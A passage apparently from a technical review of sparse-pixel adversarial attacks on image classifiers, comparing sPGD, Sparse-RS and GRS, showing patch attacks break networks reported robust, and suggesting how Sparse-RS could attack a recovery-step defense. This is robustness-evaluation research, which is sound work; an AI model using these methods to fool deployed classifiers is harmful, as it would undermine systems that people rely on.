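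Zhong and Liu trained this network against sPGD itself. Training can lower the loss on sPGD's images by making the network robust, or by making its gradients point towards harmless pixels. The second seems to have happened to some extent, since partway through an attack on sAT or sTRADES, the pixels that the gradient ranks highest tend to do less damage than those it ranks lower. On the other CIFAR-10 networks trained on attacks, the ranking was at least weakly correct.

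sPGD has no protection against this because it accepts every step, including those that help the classifier. Sparse-RS checks the actual result, so a misleading gradient can't affect it. A simple model shows how much the check is worth. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 and needs 10 useful ones among them. If the attack moves blindly and accepts every step, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If it swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average, even though its proposals are just as blind.

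The check also matters for real networks, which are more complex than this. When GRS accepted every swap, the share of CIFAR-10 images it failed to break rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points.

### Patches within the pixel budget

All of these attacks search for scattered pixels, but an attacker with an ℓ0 budget can also change adjacent pixels. Zhong and Liu tested their networks separately against patches, and the results show that the figures for scattered pixels overstate robustness to ℓ0 attacks.

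Two patches of 10 × 10 pixels change at most 200 pixels, so they are a permitted attack with t = 200. They reduced the accuracy of the sAT network on ImageNet-100 to 10.0%, compared with 61.2% under sparse-AutoAttack, which searched for 200 scattered pixels. Both tests list a clean accuracy of 86.2%, so they presumably used the same network. If so, its accuracy against 200 arbitrary changes is about 10% at most. On CIFAR-10, two patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which change at most 18 pixels, likewise reduced the accuracy of sTRADES to 46.7%, compared with 58.0% under GRS with 20 pixels.

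The searches probably miss these attacks because they start with scattered pixels and do not favour neighbouring ones. Sparse-RS and GRS also keep only changes that immediately improve the attack, and a block may do little damage until most of it is in place. Anyone who measures robustness to t arbitrary pixels should therefore also try patches of up to t pixels.

Training on patches raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 against the two 10 × 10 patches from 10.0% to 35.8%. Masking still looks better against patches. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser certified 53.0% of photographs from the full ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, five times the area of the two smaller patches combined. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but PatchCleanser's accuracy is proven, while a better attack could still lower the 35.8%.

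None of the networks in the tests of sPGD, faster training or GRS has a recovery step in front of it. Testing one that does would be easy with Sparse-RS, which needs only the final output. An attacker could apply it to iterative hard thresholding and the classifier together without differentiating either. Jumps in the output when iterative hard thresholding switches which waves or pixels it keeps would not stop the search, because Sparse-RS only compares the results before and after each swap it tries.
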